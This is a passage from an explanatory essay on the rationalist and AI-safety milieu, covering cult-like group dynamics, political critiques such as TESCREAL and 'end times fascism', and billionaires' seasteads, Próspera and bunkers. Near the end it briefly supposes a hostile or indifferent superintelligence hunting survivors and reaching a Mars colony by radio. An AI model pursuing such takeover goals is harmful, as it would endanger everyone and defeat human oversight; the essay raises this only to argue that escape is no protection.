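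Fear of AI makes this worse. Someone who expects extinction soon may see no point in becoming a nurse or a novelist, but few people have the skills for AI research. Those who don't may attach themselves to any project that promises to help. A leader who wants money or obedience can take advantage of this, because almost any sacrifice can look small compared with the survival of humanity.

The same fear helped some people, however. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got out of bed because he thought the future depended on his learning to program, and he found a programming job. In Brennan's view, contact with the outside world distinguished the healthy groups. People at Benton House learned to drive and wrote posts for LessWrong, while people in the unhealthy groups had ten-hour conversations about whether eating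 the last chip was a sign of disloyalty. CFAR usually tested its new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour, and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help.

Long before these events, Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay, "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultishness unless it keeps working against the tendency. In another essay he described "evaporative cooling": when something goes wrong in a group, the moderate members leave first, so those who remain are more extreme on average and have fewer people to restrain them. This fits the Zizians, who left a larger community and took its most anxious members with them.

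A third essay, "Guardians of Ayn Rand", is the most relevant to libertarians. Rand preached reason and independent judgement, yet her inner circle treated her opinions as final. In 1968 she expelled her chief disciple after their affair ended, and her followers had to take her side. Her movement had no interest in AI, but it shows that people can conform even when their creed is to think for themselves. Taylor noticed the same thing among rationalists. "They do outsource their thinking to others," she told Brennan, "but not to the typical authorities."

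Such warnings have not been enough. Rationalists circulated a public alert about Ziz in February 2023, almost two years before the deaths of Lind and Maland, but it could not protect people who had never heard of LessWrong.

### Nobody knows the rate

Whether half a dozen strange groups is a lot depends on how many a community of this size and kind would normally produce. People who distrust authority and enjoy ideas that others reject tend to try several unconventional movements, and some of them would probably have ended up in a bad group in the Bay Area even without concern about AI.

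Taylor counted herself and at least three other people in the immediate circle of MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric hospitals. This count is also hard to interpret because nobody agrees on how large the circle was. Roughly 1 percent of American adults receive inpatient psychiatric treatment in a given year, so four cases over two years would be about normal for a circle of 200 people but five times the expected number for a circle of 40.

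No study appears to have compared these groups with start-ups, graduate schools or meditation centres that attract similar people, though one could be done. In 1979 the sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended workshops run by the Unification Church, or "Moonies" as the press called its members. About nine in ten never joined, and most of those who did soon left, which was hard to reconcile with the popular belief that the church could brainwash anyone. The same method would suit CFAR's workshops.

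## Whom do the political critics say these ideas serve?

Critics on the left usually argue that powerful people's talk about the end of the world benefits the rich men of the technology industry, who get lower taxes, weaker regulation and a flattering account of their own importance. This complaint is older than public worry about AI. Barbrook and Cameron (1995) attacked the politics of the Californian computer industry in *The Californian Ideology* when Eliezer Yudkowsky was a teenager, five years before his institute was founded.

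### Libertarians on public money

Barbrook and Cameron, who taught in London, described a blend of hippie individualism, free-market economics and technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. They thought this blend suited a "virtual class" of well-paid programmers and entrepreneurs because it made political argument seem pointless. For example, someone who believes computers will inevitably dissolve big government has no reason to discuss whether phone companies should connect poor neighbourhoods.

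Their best evidence was historical. Federal money had paid for California's irrigation, highways and universities, and the Pentagon had spent decades buying planes, missiles and electronics there. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. When Japanese firms threatened the American chip industry, Silicon Valley's libertarians joined a government-sponsored cartel.

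Later examples include Palantir, which sells software to governments, and SpaceX, which grew on contracts from NASA and the Pentagon. Marc Andreessen also wants Washington to help the industry beat China. Many opponents of the state evidently owe it much of their wealth. They could still be right about the state, since a libertarian can reply that private investors would have built computers anyway, though perhaps later.

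AI has only a small part in the essay, which mentions "the West Coast's Extropian cult" once. In its interpretation, rich white Californians who depend on other people's labour seek AI because they want a golem, a strong and loyal slave. That may describe an investor who hopes software will replace his staff, but Yudkowsky fears nearly the reverse, that the servant will not obey. The essay also says that people will always have to invent, build and maintain the machines. The AI employees who warned Washington in July 2026 that their companies might soon automate AI research evidently doubt that people will always be needed for this work.

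The publisher of *The Internet Revolution*, a later edition of the essay, says the corporate takeover of the internet has vindicated it. That is true of the essay's warning about private power, but not of its remedy. Barbrook and Cameron presented Minitel, a French network whose nationalised phone company gave away terminals, as the model for Europe. France shut Minitel down in 2012, long after the internet had overtaken it.

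The journalist Paulina Borsook, who had written for *Wired*, knew the industry more closely. In *Cyberselfish* (2000), which grew out of a 1996 magazine essay, she wrote that libertarian assumptions were so common in high technology that people there hardly noticed them. She complained that engineers whose industry began with public money resented taxes and gave little to charity. Later evidence supports only part of this. The technology founders whom Broockman and colleagues surveyed disliked regulation, but most would accept higher taxes for universal health care. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have also given away a great deal of money. Borsook may still have been right about the 1990s, when nobody ran a comparable survey.

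### The TESCREAL family tree

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed the name "TESCREAL" for the whole cluster of beliefs. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that people and machines will spread through space and remake it. Longtermists think the far future matters most, because nearly everybody who will ever live may live then. Torres had been a longtermist but came to think the idea was dangerous.

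Their paper, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, is about why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI able to do any intellectual task that a human can. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, much of the motive is rooted in "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. The first eugenicists followed Francis Galton and tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism and its descendants in that second wave. They argue that the seven movements have common ancestors and overlapping members, that all expect either paradise or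 doom, that the old prejudices survive in them, and that billionaires have given them enormous influence.

The main link to the first wave is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper's evidence, lists several more recent items:

- In 1996, leading members of the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence, and others worried that the press would call them neo-Nazis.
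- Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism tried out a score for people's long-term value that took points off for an average IQ.

Some of the critics' evidence is damning. In *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023), Torres recalls coming across a 1996 email in which Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student, wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised in January 2023 and called the email disgusting. The entry on "dysgenic pressures" is much weaker evidence, because Bostrom added in the same passage that human evolution is too slow to matter before other developments overtake it. A minority of LessWrong's readers also held such views about race, so the critics did not invent the prejudice.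 The paper has much less evidence that this prejudice explains why anybody builds AGI.

### What shared ancestry can show

Galton also devised statistical regression, and his fellow eugenicist Karl Pearson developed the standard measure of correlation. Researchers now use both to detect racial bias in software. Huxley was the first head of UNESCO and helped found the World Wildlife Fund. An idea's origins are a good reason to check it for old prejudices, but people often use their predecessors' tools and words without sharing their purposes.

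The movements in the bundle do share a history. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Robin Hanson met on the Extropians' list, and many of the same donors appear repeatedly. But the label is less useful for predicting what any given person wants. Jaiswal lists the billionaires whom Gebru and Torres connect with the bundle, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin and Andreessen. Yet Andreessen and Tallinn are on opposite sides over regulation, and Thiel counts Yudkowsky among the Antichrist's helpers.

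Brennan's main objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* is that the acronym groups together people who disagree. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to AI research, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan concedes that both men hold premises that outsiders find strange, namely that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon get very odd, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice that both believe in elections. But according to Brennan, Torres writes as if everyone who accepts one item in the acronym accepts the rest. Many effective altruists fear AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

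Torres, quoted by DAIR, has replied that the accelerationists' and effective altruists' visions are "more or less identical". That is roughly true of their visions of the distant future, but the two sides want opposite laws in the near term.

Gebru and Torres also argue, separately from their history of these ideas, that a system meant to do everything is inherently unsafe because nobody can write a complete set of tests for it. By contrast, an engineer can test a program that reads X-rays by giving it X-rays with known diagnoses. Gebru and Torres call the general systems "unscoped" and recommend building AI for well-defined tasks. Yudkowsky would describe the danger differently but would welcome the recommendation. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres criticises Yudkowsky for endorsing the threat of military force, but Brennan asks how anybody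 could enforce a moratorium without it.

### Does the talk of danger serve the companies?

The paper also argues that AI companies use the language of safety to escape blame. A company that says it is protecting humanity from extinction sounds responsible, which draws attention away from the workers it underpays or the users it misleads today. This is a plausible account of a firm that warns about superintelligence and keeps building it.

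Pérez-Urbina (2025) offers some evidence in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*. He coded, sentence by sentence, 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, and counted the claims that treat technology as the best answer to social problems. Such claims generally increased after the launch of ChatGPT. Executives often admitted a risk just before proposing more technology as the solution. But they differed enough that Pérez-Urbina concludes they are "not a monolithic bloc". Fourteen texts cannot establish how executives in general think, and Pérez-Urbina makes no claim about how the texts affect readers.

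In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) explains how investors might gain. A promise to transform civilisation at some unstated date can survive many disappointments, whereas a promise about a specific product such as insulin fails visibly if the product does not work. The broader promise also appeals to more kinds of investor because each can imagine a different use. The paper calls this "deep hype". The mechanism is believable, and the Singularity Institute's failed forecast of its own success shows how an expectation can outlive a missed date.

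The paper is less reliable about politics. Belsunces Gonçalves groups "cyberlibertarians and longtermists" together as people who reject democratic regulation of technology, but many longtermists have spent years asking for regulation. So have many AI employees, although a slowdown would probably cost them money. Some may expect their employers to write the rules, as David Sacks suspects. But someone who only wanted investment to continue would not lobby to give officials the power to block training runs.

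### The end of the world as an excuse

Longtermism can lead to alarming calculations. Globaia cites Bostrom's estimate that 10⁵⁸ digital people could one day live in the accessible universe. On that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁸ would be worth ten billion lives on average, more than everyone now alive. Critics reasonably ask what someone who accepts this calculation would refuse to do.

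Few people who work on AI safety need such numbers. If the chance that AI kills everyone is one in ten, the expected loss is 800 million people alive today. Brennan points out that nobody seems to have reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion danger, and that philosophers mostly treat arguments of that kind as paradoxes to solve. Longtermism might also strengthen the case for dealing with climate change. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan thinks a longtermist who looked only at that figure should consider banning aeroplanes for a while. On this view, the critics and the longtermists disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is.

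The astrophysicist Adam Becker thinks the danger is largely imaginary. Duran explains in *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy* that Becker attacks hopes for AGI, immortality and space colonies together in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). Becker's case is strongest on space. Mars has toxic soil, heavy radiation and no breathable air, and he argues that Earth was a better place to live even just after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Naked Capitalism's *Book Review* (2025) quotes his conclusion that "Nobody's going to boldly go anywhere", perhaps ever.

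Becker also makes a moral argument, through an interview with the astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz. Walkowicz observes that billionaires talk about killer asteroids and rogue AI but seem uninterested in climate change, and compares the plan to "back up" humanity elsewhere to a "Get Out of Jail Free card". This is a fair criticism of anyone who neglects the earth because humanity could move to Mars. It applies poorly to effective altruists, whose largest funders pay for malaria nets as well as AI research. It also applies poorly to the fear of AI, because people who expect a machine to kill everyone usually say that no one could escape it.

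Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor make the broadest accusation, first in an April 2025 Guardian essay on what they call "end times fascism" and then in a book, *End Times Fascism* (Klein and Taylor, 2026). They argue that Christian nationalists who welcome disasters as signs of the Messiah, governments that fortify their borders, and technology investors who want private cities have all given up on a liveable world for everyone. A long extract in The Nerd Reich, *'End Times Fascism'*, says that such people "have made peace with mass death". Klein told Democracy Now! that the fascists of the 1930s at least promised their followers a better future, whereas today's are "actively betting against the future".

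Those descriptions fit different people. Andreessen and Ray Kurzweil promise a future so bright that their critics call it a fantasy, while Yudkowsky expects mass death and is trying to get governments to prevent it. The phrase about betting against the future better describes someone who buys a bunker and does nothing else.

"Fascism" is also a poor name for the exit projects. Fascists wanted an all-powerful nation, while seasteaders want thousands of tiny jurisdictions that compete for residents, and some libertarians, including Bryan Caplan, favour open borders. A private city whose residents cannot vote is still undemocratic, and Curtis Yarvin's version would be a dictatorship. Klein and Taylor are more convincing when they say that most people reject the dark prophecies of the powerful and want a say in the future. The ballot measures against data centres suggest that people do want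 a say. But most Americans now tell pollsters that they have some fear for human survival, so this fear is no longer confined to the rich.

### What became of the escape plans

The Nation (2025) accuses Thiel and other plutocrats of planning "secession from society and the human species", by way of seasteads, Mars, cryonics and AI. Thiel did write in 2009 that libertarians should look for places beyond politics, and some people have tried to build them. This is what the best-known attempts produced on earth:

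| Project | What people built | For how many | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasteads | A floating cabin off Thailand, 2019 | Two | The Thai navy removed it |
| Próspera, Honduras | Homes, offices and clinics on the island of Roatán | About 2,000 registered by 2024, many living elsewhere | Honduras's Supreme Court struck down its legal basis in 2024 |
| Network School, Malaysia | Courses and lodging in an existing hotel, from 2024 | About 150 at first, several hundred by 2025 | Malaysian law applies |
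| Thiel's lodge, New Zealand | Nothing | Plans for about two dozen guests | Planning officials refused permission in 2022 |

Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, co-founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 with $500,000 from Thiel. Thiel's donations to the institute probably came to between $1 million and $2 million in total, close to what he gave MIRI. The institute reached a preliminary agreement with French Polynesia in 2017, but local people objected and the government let it lapse. In 2020 three seasteading entrepreneurs bought a cruise ship to moor off Panama, but they could not find an insurer and gave it up. No community settled permanently in international waters in the institute's first seventeen years. Thiel left the institute's board in 2011 and said in 2017 that the engineering for seasteads was not quite feasible.

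Próspera got much further because it is on land. Honduras had created special zones that could write most of their own business law, and investors including Thiel and Andreessen backed a fund that put money into the project. The Honduran Congress repealed the zones in 2022. Próspera's developers then claimed almost $11 billion from Honduras before an international tribunal, arguing that a treaty protected their rights for decades. The project was meant as an exit from existing governments, yet it depends on treaties and judges to hold a small country to its promises. Nasry Asfura, a president friendlier to business, took office in January 2026, but his election did not undo the Honduran court's ruling against the zones.

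The Nerd Reich quotes Klein and Taylor's explanation for these disappointments: "most self-respecting rich people don't actually want to live on floating oil rigs". They add that Próspera might be nice for a holiday. Their explanation seems right, and it weakens the claim that the wealthy are leaving.

In *The Network State* (2022), Balaji Srinivasan proposed that a community with a common purpose should form online, buy scattered pieces of land together and eventually win diplomatic recognition. His Network School, in a half-empty development near Singapore, is a first step. Buterin organised a milder experiment in 2023, when about 200 people lived together in Montenegro for two months. Both are more like long conferences than countries, and no government has recognised a network state.

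The owners of the retreats want to survive a crisis, not found a society. The writer Douglas Rushkoff gave the most famous account of them. Five wealthy men from technology investing and hedge funds paid him to come to a desert resort, where he expected to give a speech about the future of technology. They asked him whether New Zealand or Alaska was safer, and how to keep control of their armed guards once money had lost its value. One wondered about locks on the food supply that only he could open. Rushkoff advised them to treat their guards well now.

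Rushkoff did not name the men, so the story rests on his word, and five people who sought out such a conversation are a biased sample. In a later article, *‘We will coup whoever we want!’*, he describes Thiel's 193-hectare estate in New Zealand as a "doomsday" escape with a spa and a meditation lounge. He also says there that Musk wants a Martian city of a million people at up to $10 billion each, which would cost more than eighty years of world output. Musk gave the $10 billion figure in 2016 as the price with existing methods, and hoped to reduce it to about $200,000.

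There is better evidence that preparations are common. The investor Reid Hoffman guessed in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some kind of "apocalypse insurance". Mark Zuckerberg has an underground shelter in Hawaii, which he has played down as a basement. But buying insurance is weak evidence of what the buyer expects. A $20 million retreat is 0.2 percent of a $10 billion fortune, equivalent to $400 for somebody with $200,000. Many people spend that much on a generator without believing that society is about to collapse.

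### Why AI is a hard case for exit

Moving away protects people from dangers that stay in one place, such as a tax, a riot or an unfriendly regulator. It can also protect them from a pandemic. New Zealand kept Covid-19 out for long periods and had very few deaths in the first two years because its government strictly controlled who came in. In March 2020 it closed the border to nearly everyone who was not a citizen or resident, which would have excluded most foreigners who owned a retreat there. Thiel could have entered because New Zealand had made him a citizen in 2011, after he had spent only twelve days in the country.

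A superintelligence with hostile or indifferent goals would be much harder to avoid. Unlike a virus, it might look for survivors if it expected people to interfere with its plans, and it might need the land or energy that a refuge uses. Mars would be no better a refuge, because software could reach it by radio in about 3 to 22 minutes, while a spacecraft takes six months or more, and colonists would depend on computers for air and water.

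*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes how Musk heard this argument. After meeting Demis Hassabis of DeepMind at a conference in 2012, Musk showed him around the SpaceX factory and explained that a colony on Mars could preserve human consciousness after a world war or an asteroid strike. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Musk was silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind so he could monitor its work.

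Thiel told a sharper version of the story to Ross Douthat in June 2025. In the New York Times interview excerpted in Hot Air's *Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Mars as the New Frontier* (2025), Musk and Hassabis each say they are working on the most important project in the world. Hassabis then tells Musk that "my A.I. will be able to follow you to Mars", and Musk goes quiet. Thiel thought Musk did not absorb the point until 2024. At a dinner that year, Thiel said he wanted to leave the country if Donald Trump lost, and Musk replied, "There's nowhere to go."

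Both accounts describe the silence, but they differ on what Musk concluded. In Isaacson's, Musk worries that machines might dispose of humanity. According to UnHerd (2025), Thiel said Musk had come to believe that "the socialist US government, the woke AI would follow you to Mars". That fear is political, and a colony could in principle vote against such politics or write its own software. Thiel was also describing someone else's change of mind. In the spring of 2023 Musk told Isaacson that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing", and in May 2025 he was still telling Fox News that a colony was essential to the survival of civilisation. In February 2026 he said SpaceX would build a city on the Moon first. He may have lost faith in Mars as a libertarian paradise while still wanting to go there.

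A refuge could still protect its owner from some of the trouble AI may cause, such as unrest after mass unemployment or a disease that terrorists designed with a chatbot's help. Sam Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he kept guns, gold and gas masks and might fly to New Zealand with Thiel in a pandemic, but he said in 2023 that none of this would help if AGI went wrong. The critics are therefore least convincing where they treat fear of superintelligence as part of a plan to escape. A billionaire who really fears superintelligence has the same reason as everyone else to want the danger prevented. He also has the money to try building it first, in the hope of controlling it, and the critics' worries about private power apply much more strongly to that project than to any bunker.
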